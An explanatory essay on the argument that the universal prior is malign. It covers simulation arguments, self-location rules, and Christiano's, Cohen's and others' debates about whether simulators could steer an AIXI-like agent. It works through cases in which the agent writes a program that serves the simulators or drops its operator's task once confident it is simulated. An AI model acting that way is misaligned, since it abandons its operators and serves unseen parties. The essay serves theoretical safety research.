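A hypothesis's description length depends on the universal computer used to measure it. One computer might have the Game of Life as a built-in instruction that takes 5 bits, while another needs 100 bits to define the game. Switching from the second computer to the first multiplies the weight of hypotheses that start from the Game of Life by up to 2⁹⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁸, and leaves the weight of a hypothesis about ordinary physics roughly unchanged. A designer could even build a universal computer on which a favourite hypothesis takes a single bit.

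Defenders of the universal prior usually reply that the predictions of any two universal priors almost surely converge, whichever computers define them. Translating between the computers adds only a fixed number of bits, so the merging-of-opinions theorem applies.

Two agents that use different universal computers can make the same forecasts and still disagree about whether they are in a simulation. If one starts at a million to one against an exact simulation and the other at a thousand to one in its favour, their odds differ by a factor of a billion. An exact simulation would produce the same data as the real world, so if both agents take the same actions and receive the same data, that difference will never shrink.

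Requiring a "natural" computer, perhaps one that resembles an ordinary programming language, has two problems. If we choose it because known physics has a fairly short program in such languages, we are using evidence to choose a prior that was supposed to come before any evidence. We also can't call one computer simpler than another without a standard of simplicity, which the choice of computer was meant to provide.

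Even after choosing a specific computer, nobody could calculate the lengths of the shortest programs. Writing a program for a hypothesis proves that the shortest one is no longer than that. Proving that it is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without printing anything. No general method can tell which of them will eventually print the right output. Nobody has written a program of any length for the base world or its simulated rivals.

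Dividing the program into a world and an output rule is also a guess, because the shortest program that produces the agent's data might mix the two. For example, an output rule could reuse the bits that encode the laws of physics as coordinates, and whatever lies at those coordinates would then take very few extra bits to locate. There may also be short programs that work in some way nobody has imagined, with no recognisable physics and no pointer. It seems plausible that the shortest explanation of one's experience is a lawful world with an observer in it, but this is an assumption about all computable programs, and people have examined very few of them.

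### The simulation argument

Another reason to take simulations seriously has nothing to do with program length. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an argument based on counting observers. Suppose a fraction f of civilisations at our stage become able to simulate whole histories full of people like their ancestors, and that those civilisations run N such histories each on average. If each simulated history has about as many people as a real one, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

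$$\frac{fN}{fN+1}$$

If one civilisation in a thousand becomes able to simulate histories like ours and runs a million of them, the average number of simulated histories per civilisation (fN) is 1,000, and 99.9% of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Bostrom concluded that at least one of three things must be true: almost no civilisations reach that stage, almost none that do are interested in running such simulations, or almost everybody with experiences like ours is in one.

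Bostrom uses a principle of indifference to turn the fraction of observers who are simulated into a probability that any one of them is. If you know that a fraction x of the people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing else you know bears on whether you are one of them, then your confidence that you are simulated should be x. He did not conclude that we are simulated, because his argument leaves the other two possibilities open.

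The argument also assumes that a simulated brain would have experiences like ours. This assumption matters less for the agent in the room because it is already a program, and the same program can run on data from a physical keyboard or a simulated one.

A more awkward problem is that we use the physics and computers around us to estimate how many histories a civilisation could simulate. If we are in a simulation, these may be poor evidence about the computers outside it. The argument works best for simulators whose world is much like the one we observe.

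### Two rules for self-location

Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the original room is the only one. It assigns the other 10% to a world where nine faithful simulated copies run alongside the original, each with the same history. How confident should it be that it is in a copy?

One rule keeps the agent's credence in each world unchanged and divides it equally among the observers in that world who share the agent's history. If the agent gives 10% credence to a world containing one original and nine copies, each of the ten observers gets 1%, so the copies together get 9%. This rule is a simple version of the self-sampling assumption.

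The other rule, the self-indication assumption, first multiplies each world's prior probability by the number of such observers it contains. The world with one room gets 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the world with ten gets 0.1 × 10 = 1. Dividing by the total, 1.9, gives the world with copies a probability of about 53%. Nine of the ten rooms in that world are copies, so the agent should be about 47% confident that it is in a copy.

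Bostrom's principle of indifference is compatible with both rules, since both give the agent a 90% chance of being a copy if the nine copies exist. The rules differ in the probability they assign to the world that contains the copies, and the gap grows with the number of copies. With n copies, the first rule gives the agent a probability of 0.1n/(n + 1) of being a copy, which never reaches 10%. The second gives n/(n + 10), which is 50% for ten copies and 99% for 990.

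The Sleeping Beauty problem favours weighting by observers. Experimenters toss a fair coin while someone sleeps. They wake her once if it lands heads and on two separate days if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. In 1,000 repetitions, about 500 wakings follow heads and about 1,000 follow tails. It seems that she should therefore give heads a probability of one third whenever she wakes, as the second rule recommends, whereas the first rule gives one half.

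Weighting hypotheses by their number of observers can make an agent very confident without good reason. Suppose physicists had two equally well-supported theories of the universe, and one implied a trillion times as many observers in our situation. A philosopher who weighted by observers could tell them that an experiment was unnecessary because that theory was almost certainly true. The rule also fails when a world contains infinitely many copies of the agent. It makes the agent certain that it is in that world, but the agent can't then divide that certainty equally among the copies.

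### What copies cost under the universal prior

The universal prior gives weight to programs and has no rule for counting observers. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* describes the weight of a string of bits as the probability that a universal computer will output it when given a random program. (UDASSA combines "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption".) If the string is one observer's data, a program that computes a world with a thousand matching observers still has to output the data of one of them, and specifying which one takes bits.

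Suppose L bits are enough to compute an outer world and list the N machines in it that run the room. Choosing one machine from the list takes another log₂ N bits, so each copy has a weight of 2^(−L)/N. All the copies together have

$$N \times 2^{-(L+\log_2 N)} = N \times \frac{2^{-L}}{N} = 2^{-L}$$

The simulated-reward hypothesis gets the same prior weight however many copies of the room a civilisation runs, even a trillion. With 1,024 copies, there are 1,024 programs instead of one, but each is 10 bits longer and so has 1/1,024 of the weight.

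The result also holds when the addresses differ in length. The first machine could have a 1-bit address, the second a 2-bit address, the third a 3-bit address and so on, for shares of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. As long as no address is the beginning of another, the shares can't add up to more than one (Kraft's inequality). Even infinitely many copies therefore have a combined weight of at most 2^(−L), and there is no need to divide certainty into infinitely many equal shares.

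Unequal address lengths can make identical agents accept a bet that loses them reward overall, though. Suppose there are two identical copies of the room, and the address of the first takes 1 bit while the address of the second takes 3. An agent in either copy should be 80% confident that it is in the first. Both agents are offered a bet that gains them 0.1 units of reward if they are in the first copy and loses them 0.2 if they are in the second. Each calculates an expected gain of 0.04 and accepts, so the first gains 0.1 and the second loses 0.2. The second agent is just as real as the first, and it is hard to see why the length of an address should make it expect to be somewhere else.

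The cancellation also depends on how the output rule works. A rule might pick at random among all the rooms that match the agent's history, including the original. To stay short, the rule would have to identify these rooms by a common feature, since writing out the history would take too many bits. In a world with one original and nine copies, the copies would hold nine tenths of the weight, and with a trillion copies the original would keep almost none. Adding copies would not make the world as a whole more probable, which matches the self-sampling assumption.

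If the rule instead picks at random from a larger pool of fixed size, such as all the machines in the world, extra copies make the world as a whole more probable, because each one raises the chance that the pick lands on a matching room. If 1 machine in a million runs the room, the world gives the agent's data a probability of about a millionth, and if 1,000 in a million run it, about a thousandth. This resembles the self-indication assumption.

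Dai concludes that simulations can far outweigh the original, which is very different from the conclusion about cancelling copies. In his example, a civilisation runs a trillion simulations of a planet. Dai accounts for the bits needed to find each simulation, but the original takes about as many bits to find in its own world. If any planet, real or simulated, takes 60 bits to find, the original's share of the weight is 2⁻⁶⁰, and a trillion simulations (about 2⁴⁰) together have about 2⁻²⁰.

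The disagreement is therefore about whether the original has a shorter address than a typical simulation. If some feature of the original lets an output rule find it with 15 bits, its share is 2⁻¹⁵, which is 32 times the combined share of the trillion simulations. If some simulations also have short addresses, the simulations' share rises again. Nobody knows which case applies to our planet, let alone to one keyboard on it.

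Dai also assumes that civilisations at our stage fairly often go on to run such simulations. He allows that some can't or won't, but expects the others to run enough simulations to make up for them. If one civilisation in a million runs a trillion simulations, there are still a million simulations for every original.

It isn't clear what should count as one copy. If someone slices an outer computer with wires two atoms thick lengthwise, the result could be two working computers with wires one atom thick. An output rule that picks atoms at random gives the two thin computers together the same weight as the original, while a rule that picks computers at random gives them twice as much. The agent running on the computer doesn't notice the split, but the probability it should assign to being there depends on which rule has the shorter program.

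### Whether the worry needs the universal prior

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, contends that the focus on program length is a distraction. In his example, humanity asks a truthful and very capable Oracle whether the President will, ten years from now, approve of going to war with an alien neighbour or of giving in to its demands. Ordinary forecasting favours war. But the Oracle reasons that simulating only an Oracle and its observations would take little computation, and that there may be millions of such simulations for every real crisis. It decides that it is probably in one of them, guesses what its simulators want, and predicts that the President will approve of giving in.

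The Oracle reaches this conclusion by counting observers, as Bostrom does. Matolcsi uses the universal prior only to handle an infinite universe, where there are infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, so it makes no sense to ask which group is larger. The universal prior provides a way to weight observers instead of counting them. With counting, the simulators matter because they live in a big universe and can run many simulations. With the universal prior, they might run only one, in a simple universe and at a place that takes few bits to specify. Matolcsi finds it intuitive to give simpler universes more weight. He finds it "very wacky" to do the same for moments within a universe, but he has no better proposal.

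He also thinks most of the technical objections miss the point. If intelligent life can't arise in very simple worlds, the argument can instead rely on simulators in a universe like ours who run many simulations. That answer works if the Oracle counts observers. Under the universal prior, it works only if the extra simulations add weight, which requires that the original's address not be much shorter than theirs.

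The story shows, as the comparison of program lengths does not, that two people in the same situation can reasonably disagree about whether it is simulated. When the Oracle's advice results in the aliens getting a border planet, a farmer there objects that nobody who only wanted to influence an Oracle would simulate his life in detail. He is right from his point of view. The Oracle agrees that the point would be valid if the farmer existed, but on its hypothesis he is only a sentence it heard. In the room with the screen, the agent could likewise be fairly confident that it lives in a simulation containing little besides itself, while the operator has much less reason to think so.

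For the same reason, the probability can change from one moment to the next. Matolcsi supposes that simulators use about as much computing power on small simulations of interesting moments as on simulations of the whole Earth. Suppose, with invented figures, that people in a whole-Earth simulation spend a millionth of their time thinking about simulations, while people in the small simulations spend a tenth of theirs. If both kinds of simulation contain equally many moments of experience, someone who notices that they are thinking about simulations should consider it 100,000 times as likely that they are in a small one as in a whole-Earth one. An hour later, on the beach, they should consider a small simulation much less likely than they did before.

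Despite these probabilities, Matolcsi makes decisions mostly as if he were in the base world, because a real civilisation may determine the future of many planets and a small simulation determines very little. He thinks the people in his story went wrong mainly by asking the Oracle for a probability instead of weighting each possibility by how much depended on their decision. AIXI has no reason to weight possibilities this way, because its reward at each step is between 0 and 1 in every world-model, however many planets are at stake.

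One commenter on the story thought that a superintelligent Oracle would be making an elementary mistake to conclude that it was in a simulation. Matolcsi answered that it would be correct, since most beings like it are simulated. Another called the Oracle defective because it predicts what happens in simulated worlds, while its users want to know what happens in the real one. Matolcsi agreed that nobody knows how to build an Oracle that honestly reports its probabilities, and described the story as a thought experiment with little bearing on the near future. A third reader made a stronger objection, doubting that small simulations take little compute, since every detail they make up has to stay consistent, such as the text of the book on the operator's shelf.

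The most general objection was that the whole argument is too informal. The commenter who raised it didn't believe that such considerations apply to people, Oracles or the universal prior, because it is very easy to misjudge description lengths by intuition. The commenter still liked Matolcsi's version because it made clear that no important step had ever rested on a reliable calculation. One defender thought the ordinary simulation argument was still fairly strong, but had low confidence in the rest, such as the Oracle's assumption that most of its simulations exist to influence it. Another agreed that the arguments are informal and could easily be wrong, but took this as a reason to be very uncertain rather than to dismiss them.

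The critic who had called the argument too informal later accepted, in *Changing my mind*, that it has no obvious logical flaw. The critic still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", meaning that simulators would not gain control of its predictions. In the comments, another sceptic expected the argument to fail at one of the listed obstacles as soon as somebody tried to make it precise. Neither side has calculated the relevant description lengths.

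## Simulators that aim to change what the agent believes

Comparing program lengths does not explain why a simulation would match the agent's history for years and then stop. Paul Christiano proposed a reason in 2016. A civilisation in some simple world might realise that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make decisions. It could then make its own world produce the data those people have been seeing, so that they give its world more weight in their calculations, and change the data when a false prediction would serve it best.

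These simulators influence the agent only because it gives weight to a program that contains them. They never touch the agent's computer, but what they do inside their world changes what the program predicts. If the agent is AIXI, those predictions include its reward.

### The argument step by step

Mark Xu's exposition, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, starts with an invented version of the programming language Python in which every letter outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code. A 500-letter program would take 5,000 letters if written directly, but only about 550 if the programmer types each letter of exec ten times and puts ordinary Python in quotation marks. Almost every long program is shortest when written with this workaround, which also bypasses any safety features of the outer language. Simulating a world with a civilisation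 in it may be a similar workaround for producing some outputs.

Such a world could take very few bytes to specify. Programmers who compete to write short code have fitted the Game of Life into 6 bytes, which Xu counts as about 4 bytes of information. He allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square of cells and 2 bytes for an output rule that reads one cell at long intervals. He puts the total at about 16 bytes, with a range of 10 to 1,000. The inhabitants need no extra bytes because he relies on evolution to produce them. But nobody has shown that any of the 2⁶⁴ patterns that fit in the square gives rise to intelligent life, and Xu offers this part as a non-expert's guess.

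The inhabitants then have to work out that somebody may treat their world as a prediction. Christiano described this as a story in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. A very old civilisation discovers that its physics amounts to a Turing machine (an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes) with only 22 states. It has simulated many other civilisations and knows that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define simplicity. It sees nothing deep or natural about these machines, so it takes the small size of its physics as a clue that it may exist in the reasoning of somebody whose universal prior favours small Turing machines. If civilisations of this kind tend to make this discovery, specifying it takes no extra bits.

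The simulators save the most bits by choosing what to imitate. The base-world output rule has to single out one camera from everything in the universe, whereas the simulators can look for data on which somebody bases an important decision. If they want to influence a thousand such decisions and pick one at random, each gets a thousandth of their weight, a loss of only 10 bits. Xu adds that they can ignore anyone whose universal computer gives the simulators' world a long description. He guesses that between one world in a million and one in a billion uses a computer that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Ignoring the rest multiplies the weight on each remaining target by between a billion and a trillion, a gain of 30 to 40 bits.

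The simulators also have to predict well, since a single observation that their program rules out would eliminate it. No method of prediction beats the universal prior in every possible world, but the simulators can gain accuracy in worlds where somebody uses the prior to make decisions by giving up accuracy in worlds where nobody does.

The simulators copy the base world until the important decision arrives, then depart from it. A simulation that copies the base world until an arbitrary step T needs bits to specify T, which might suggest that a program that predicts well and later goes wrong must be longer than one that simply predicts well. Xu replies that the program contains a world whose inhabitants decide to wait because they understand what they will gain, so the switch doesn't have to be written into the program.

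In the room with the operator, the simulators output the text the operator types and the reward he enters. Suppose he has used the agent for a year to answer routine questions and now asks it to write the first program for a new and very powerful machine. The simulators want a program that serves their own aims. They have reproduced the whole year exactly, and in their simulation the program they want will earn a reward of 1 and an honest program will earn 0. In the base world, the honest program will earn 0.9 and the simulators' program will earn 0. If the agent cares only about its next reward and gives 30% of the weight to the simulation hypothesis, it expects 0.63 from the honest program and 0.3 from the simulators' program. At 60%, it expects 0.36 from the honest program and 0.6 from the simulators' program, so it writes the simulators' program.

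Christiano's argument concerns a predictor that only receives data. A program for the agent in the room also has to put the agent's text somewhere in the outer world where its inhabitants will notice it. The base-world hypothesis has to place the text on the right screen. Both hypotheses therefore need some added complexity to specify where the text goes, and nobody has estimated which needs more.

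### What the inhabitants can know about their output

Cohen's main objection is that the simulators can't know what their world outputs. In his version of the universal prior, a Turing machine computes their world on its work tapes and writes its predictions to a separate output tape that it never reads. The output tape therefore can't affect their world, so they have no evidence about what it contains. For every machine that writes a 1 in a given situation, an equally probable one writes a 0. Simulators who build an enormous beacon to send a 1 therefore have no more reason to expect a 1 than a 0.

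Christiano replied that this uncertainty reduces the weight of simulation and base-world programs equally. A base-world program also needs the right rule for turning camera data into 0s and 1s, so the possibility of swapping them halves its weight too. The simulators also don't have to know which machine they are on, because the same civilisation exists in many machines with different output rules and gains influence if even a small share of those machines output the right data. It can try to satisfy many rules at once, for instance by encoding the data in an unprecedented high-energy experiment, in the arrangement of star-sized clumps of matter, and in a quadrillion cameras.

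The builder of an ordinary camera doesn't try to make its data easy for a short program to locate. If our physics were the Game of Life, the camera's data would be an arbitrary-looking configuration of cells somewhere on a moving hard drive, and the program would need a lot of extra code to read it. Simulators who knew their own physics could write the same data where a much shorter rule would be enough to locate it. Christiano grants that the camera has an advantage because it exists earlier, in a world with less going on, but he expects this to matter little.

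Cohen's second objection was that inhabitants who believe they exist because somebody uses their world to make predictions can infer that its output has been accurate so far. Most of them would want it to stay accurate, because a wrong output might end the simulation. They would also have to believe that the output hadn't started before they evolved, and a program that waits for life needs extra bits to recognise it. Christiano answered that the output rule for a camera also has to wait, since the camera didn't exist for most of history. Xu makes the same point about rules that read a cell from the beginning of time. These rules are simple and nobody can control them, but they don't compete because they don't predict anybody's camera.

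Cohen eventually put numbers on his side of the argument by comparing the simulators with a rival program that contains no plotting civilisation. The rival searches possible worlds directly for data on which important decisions depend, and outputs those data without ever departing from them. It benefits from choosing its targets as much as the simulators do. Cohen gave his estimates as ranges, and was 50% confident that they would fall within those ranges after an hour's work.

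| What the program has to specify | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants with goals emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate data used for important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to depart later | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the simulators | 96 | |
| The rival program | 30 | 18–100 |

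On these figures, the simulators are 66 bits longer than the rival, so the odds against them are about 7 × 10¹⁹ to one. Cohen later lowered the third figure to 25, which still leaves odds of about 2 × 10¹⁵ to one against them.

Christiano thought that the first three rows could be replaced by a much shorter program that scans possible worlds for some pattern a civilisation might build as a beacon. Most of the beacons it finds would be there on purpose, which removes most of the fourth row as well. He expected this scan to be simpler than a search for important decisions. Cohen accepted that it would save a good deal, but his first impression was that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If the scan for beacons is 10 bits shorter than the search for decisions, and the only offsetting factor is 5 bits for the decision to depart, the simulators are favoured by 32 to one.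 Christiano and Cohen therefore disagree about the sign of the difference as well as its size, and neither has a program whose length could be measured.

### Whether a civilisation would want to do this

The universal prior ignores how long a program runs, but the simulators need computing power to run their simulations. They could use that power for other things they value, and Xu accepts that many might decide not to run the simulations. He replies that the same work could influence many targets, and that some worlds may have computing power to spare.

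Christiano suggested that a civilisation could also use fewer resources on average by going ahead with a probability of only 1%, which lowers its weight by about 7 bits. Cohen compared this to someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes and instead buys them with a probability of 1%. The expected price falls to $1, but the chance of getting the shoes falls to 1%. Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the simulators start with 1,000 times the weight of the intended model, they have 99.9% of the total. Acting only half the time halves their weight but still leaves them with 99.8% of the total. This argument works only if the simulators start with much more weight than the intended model, which is the point in dispute.

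Different civilisations may also want different things, so that their influences cancel out. Xu thinks the simplest world might have most of the weight, because weight falls exponentially with program length. If a hundred worlds were equally simple, each could act with 1% probability, so they would rarely interfere with each other.

He also raises the possibility that nobody tries. If every civilisation distrusts the universal prior for the reasons Christiano gave, none will use it for decisions, and there will be nothing to influence. The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar point in 2024. Would-be manipulators also want to know which world they live in, so each would be better off if nobody interfered with the prior, and careful reasoners in that position might all refrain. An opponent agreed that this was possible, but thought there might be many powerful agents who would realise that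 they might be in a simulation and, lacking a good theory of how to decide in such cases, would give in to the simulators' demands.

In 2025 a commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggested that an agent could remove simulators' motive for simulating it by refusing to do what they want. Another commenter objected that these hypotheses are not marked as coming from simulators. To the agent they are ordinary beliefs about what will happen, and it can't choose an action without beliefs.

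Christiano was confident that a civilisation that tried would beat an ordinary camera. His main uncertainty was whether any advanced civilisation would want to try. A reviewer of Xu's post thought the published objections had missed a more basic counting problem. The reviewer asked for at least a rough numerical estimate of how the number of worlds with suitable civilisations in programs up to one length compares with the number of people who use the universal prior in programs up to another.

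### Simulating a prior that nobody can compute

nostalgebraist's main doubt concerned how the simulators could study their targets. The universal prior is uncomputable and the simulators live in a computable world, so they can't calculate it or simulate anyone who does. They could simulate people who use a computable approximation. But anyone who builds an approximation for practical use will favour programs that give answers quickly, and a program that computes a universe, waits for life to evolve and then simulates other universes is extremely slow. The simulators have influence over the true universal prior, which they can't study, and almost none over the practical substitute, which they can.

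If the approximation includes the simulators' own world, they also have to simulate someone simulating them. Each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it, so by the time their simulation reaches the decision they want to influence, their own world may already have produced the relevant output.

A defender of the argument replied that the simulators need only a rough understanding. One of ten experts who advise a government can guess what will impress it without making copies of the government and the other nine experts. nostalgebraist answered with an analogy to the thin layer of air next to an aircraft wing, which takes up almost no space but can't be left out of a calculation without getting the wing's behaviour badly wrong. Here, each approximate prior contains simulators who use a cruder approximation, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small as the layers go down. The defender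 agreed that this was the crux, but thought it reasonable to start by assuming that they do. For example, a chess program can choose good moves even if it assumes that both players move at random beyond a certain depth.

AIXI by definition uses the true universal prior, which gives slow programs their full weight, so the only doubt is whether the simulators can work out what to output. For a machine someone could build, it is also uncertain whether the simulators would have any weight.

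### Copies that change the most probable environment

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a related case in which a distant superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, runs many copies of an agent, each seeing what the original sees. If the agent can't tell itself apart from the copies, the most probable explanation of its observations may be that it is one of them. The superintelligence then controls the rest of the agent's most probable environment, including who is typing to the agent. An agent whose goal is to do what its programmers want would end up serving whoever replaces them in the simulation.

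Yudkowsky's agent harms itself, because the superintelligence can influence it only through its own reasoning about what distant superintelligences would do. The agent must expect some of them to care about what happens in its part of the universe, and to understand that its beliefs about them will follow what they decide. The superintelligence would need few resources to run the copies, compared with what it would gain from control over everything the agent might later control. It would need even fewer if the agent believed in the copies without anyone having to run them.

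Yudkowsky's superintelligence relies on running many simulated copies of the agent, as do the simulators in Matolcsi's story of the Oracle. Under the universal prior, extra copies add weight to the simulation hypothesis only with certain output rules, so Yudkowsky's case applies more directly to an agent that counts observers than to AIXI.

His example is an agent that cares about the people behind its data, whereas the agent in the room cares about the reward itself. No simulator can alter a reward that the agent has already received in the base world. But the agent chooses its actions by the rewards it expects, which depend on where it thinks the next reward will come from.

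### Whether expecting simulators is a mistake

Cole Wyeth, who wrote *Changing my mind*, used to think that Christiano had not described a failure. He reasoned that if the universal prior gives the right probabilities, and these make interference by simulators likely, then everyone should expect interference, and an agent that prepares for it hasn't been tricked.

Wyeth changed his mind after conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, above all with Sam Eisenstat. He was persuaded because the universal prior, unlike human reasoning, doesn't include the assumption that a reasoner is part of its world, and this omission lets simulators save bits. He concluded that the simulators' extra weight could come from a gap in the prior, and that it was prudent to assume somebody could exploit such a gap.

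This only partly answers his earlier view. It gives a reason to distrust the bits that simulators save when they locate an observer, but not any weight they might have for other reasons, such as simpler laws. An agent without the gap could still find itself in a world where simulators are common.

Wyeth also lists remaining obstacles. Civilisations in separate worlds might have to coordinate, although none can compute the universal prior to see what the others are doing. The base world has to be computable, and preferably simple, or the simulators would have to run far more simulations to include it. The agent must also work out roughly what the simulators want, which is difficult if their world is much larger than anything the agent can model.

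In the comments, one critic argued that this last task is impossible because a simulation is compatible with any observation, so being in one tells you nothing about the simulators' values. Wyeth replied that if there were only one such civilisation, the universal prior would predict its values, though they might be hard to work out in practice. If there were several, they might still push in a common direction. Another commenter proposed simulators in the future of the agent's own world, who could reuse stored records of everything the agent had received. They would get accurate data with little effort, but the decision they wanted to influence would already be in their past.

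### Starting again after a departure

Wei Dai pointed out, in a comment that Wyeth quotes, that once a simulation has departed from the base world and served its purpose, the simulators can stop it and reuse the computing power for a new one that starts from an untouched copy of the agent's world. Suppose they can run 1,000 simulations at once and interfere in 10 of them each day. If they replace those 10, 1,000 simulations agree with the agent's entire history every morning, whereas without replacements none would after 100 days. Dai concluded that the simulations' combined weight doesn't fall relative to the base world, however long the agent goes without seeing anything odd.

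This is right if the agent counts the simulations afresh each morning. An agent with a fixed prior over programs can't do that, and the weight it gives to departures still to come shrinks towards zero as the history grows, whatever the simulators do. The simulators can spread their departures over more steps by starting new simulations, but each step then gets less weight. If simulations that depart have 1% of the prior weight, spread evenly over a million steps, each step gets one part in 100 million.

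Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion by counting descriptions. A hypothesis about a particular departure has to specify when it happens. Fewer than 2²⁰ (about a million) descriptions are shorter than 20 bits, so in a history of a billion steps, at most about one step in a thousand can have one that short. This proportion keeps falling as the history grows. An agent that sees no departures should therefore eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind.

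That could take a very long time, and the simulators have no interest in most steps anyway. If they put the same 1% on 100 important decisions, each decision gets 0.01%, which is 10,000 times what each step got when they spread the weight evenly. Wyeth accepts that fear of simulators might influence an agent for many years, particularly around important moments.

### When a single wrong prediction is enough

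In a review of Xu's post, John Wentworth argued that the simulators would lose their influence given enough data. In the long run, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any computable world, so simulators that keep making false predictions lose their weight. But this guarantee fails if the world depends on what an uncomputable predictor does, as it does with AIXI, whose actions affect its later data. Wentworth therefore saw the simulators as a symptom of a more general problem with predictors that are part of the world they predict, and expected that solving that problem would also get rid of the simulators.

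Christiano replied that simulators could behave well except on important decisions where the agent gets no feedback, or gets it too late to recover. The operator who runs the first program on the powerful machine may not get a second chance. A learner in a deterministic environment can make only a limited number of wrong predictions, but that limit does not help if the effects of the first one are irreversible.

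The same disagreement came up in the 2025 comments on *Changing my mind*. One commenter proposed a computable substitute for the universal prior that includes only programs up to a fixed length and running time, and pointed out that its total prediction error has a similar limit. A sceptic answered that simulators who almost always predict correctly stay well within the limit and can choose when to make their few errors. The sceptic said they would "maybe" have paid $400 for an explanation of how the limit rules out such simulators.

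Even Christiano doubts that this will matter much in realistic cases. He told Wentworth that a predictor whose hypotheses include agents much smarter than itself must be using its computing power very badly, which should be avoided for other reasons. Vanessa Kosoy disagreed, and expects the problem to threaten any sufficiently powerful agent whose hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs. The title of Charlie Steiner's August 2022 post accepts Christiano's conclusion but plays down its importance: "The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal." The post is one of ten on abramdemski's list, *Malign Prior Arguments*, which was last edited in February 2026. The newest is Wyeth's, from April 2025.

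### How well supported each step is

Some of the argument follows from the definition of the universal prior. Every computable world gets some weight, including any that contain civilisations, and a simulation keeps its relative weight as long as it matches the data exactly. With a fixed prior, the weight of future departures from the data is also certain to approach zero.

Evolution could plausibly produce intelligent life in a world with very simple laws, and a civilisation could plausibly plan a departure without the program having to specify one. A civilisation that tried to make its data easy to read would probably do better than the builder of an ordinary camera, although Cohen's point about the unseen output tape makes this less certain than Christiano thinks.

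The rest depends on guesses about civilisations that nobody has observed: how many would discover that their physics is simple, how many would care about decisions in other worlds, what they would want, and how many resources they would use to get it. Cohen's ranges for the simulators' side add up to 47 bits at the low end and 277 at the high end. That 230-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about 10⁶⁹.

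## How the weight changes what the agent does

The weight an agent gives to the simulated-reward hypothesis changes its behaviour only if the plan that brings the most reward in the simulation differs from the one that brings the most in the base world. If the same plan is best in both, the agent could give the hypothesis 90% of its weight and still behave exactly as if it had never considered it.

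### When the best action changes

Let V_ν(π) be the average reward per step that the agent can expect from a plan π if the world-model ν is correct. An agent that plans with the Bayes mixture values the plan at

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu\mid h)\,V_\nu(\pi)$$

Suppose one simulated-reward hypothesis σ has posterior weight p and the base-world hypothesis β has the rest. The value of a plan π is then (1 − p)V_β(π) + pV_σ(π). If the simulation is faithful for every action, V_σ(π) equals V_β(π) for every plan, so the weighted sum also equals V_β(π), whatever p is.

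Even a simulation that pays differently may leave the choice alone. If it halves every reward, the plans keep their order. If the computed operator enters 0.5 no matter what the agent does, every plan gains the same amount, and the base-world hypothesis settles the choice even with 1% of the weight. With only these two hypotheses in play, σ matters when it puts some plan above another that β prefers. (A third hypothesis complicates this slightly, because a simulation that agrees with the base world's ranking but doubles the differences can outweigh a rival that disagrees.)

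Suppose the operator asks for a summary of a document. A plain summary earns 0.8 under both hypotheses. The agent could also open with a greeting to whoever is running the simulation. In the base world, the operator finds this odd and enters 0.7. In the simulation, the people outside like it and set the reward to 1. The expected reward with the greeting is 0.7(1 − p) + p, or 0.7 + 0.3p, which exceeds 0.8 when p is greater than one third.

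In general, if deviating from the task loses L in the base world and gains G in the simulation, an agent that averages will deviate when

$$p>\frac{L}{L+G}$$

Here L is 0.1 and G is 0.2. If the greeting reduced the agent's reward in the base world by 0.5, the agent would need to be 71% confident that it was in the simulation. If the reduction were only 0.001, half a percent confidence would be enough.

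An agent that plans with only the most probable model switches at one half instead. This makes it more cautious about the greeting, but it ignores how much it could lose if that model is wrong. If the greeting earned nothing in the base world and 0.81 in the simulation, this agent would still switch at one half, for a possible gain of 0.01, whereas the averaging agent would wait until p reached about 98.8%. How the weight is divided also matters. If two simulations that reward greetings have 30% each and the base world has 40%, this agent plans with the base world and writes a plain summary, while the averaging agent adds the two simulations' weights together and writes the greeting.

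These thresholds apply when the agent chooses only once or can't change its choice later. If it can try the greeting, check the reward and return to plain summaries, it risks 0.1 on one step and may gain 0.2 on every step. Over n steps, the averaging agent should try the greeting when p exceeds 1/(1 + 2n), which is about 0.5% with 100 steps left. The agent that uses the most probable model never tries it when p is below one half, because under that model it would learn nothing from trying.

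### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that plans for the worst plausible case. It ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fixed level c, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan whose lowest value among those models is highest:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_c} V_\nu(\pi)$$

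M_c is the set of models the agent has taken. If c is close to zero, the set contains only the most probable model. If c is 95%, the agent writes a plain summary as long as the base world is in the set, because the greeting might earn only 0.7. It switches to the greeting when the simulation alone has more than 95% of the weight.

The result is very different if the simulation also gives plain summaries a reward of 0. The table shows the weight at which each agent starts to write greetings.

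| How the agent plans | Simulation gives 0.8 for a plain summary | Simulation gives 0 for a plain summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 33% | 9% |
| Most probable model | 50% | 50% |
| Worst case over 95% of the weight | 95% | 5% |

In the second column, the simulation enters the pessimistic agent's set as soon as it has 5% of the weight. A plain summary might then earn nothing, while a greeting earns at least 0.7, so the agent chooses the greeting. A small chance of losing everything is enough to change what the agent does, although it must be nearly certain of a promised reward before it will act on it.

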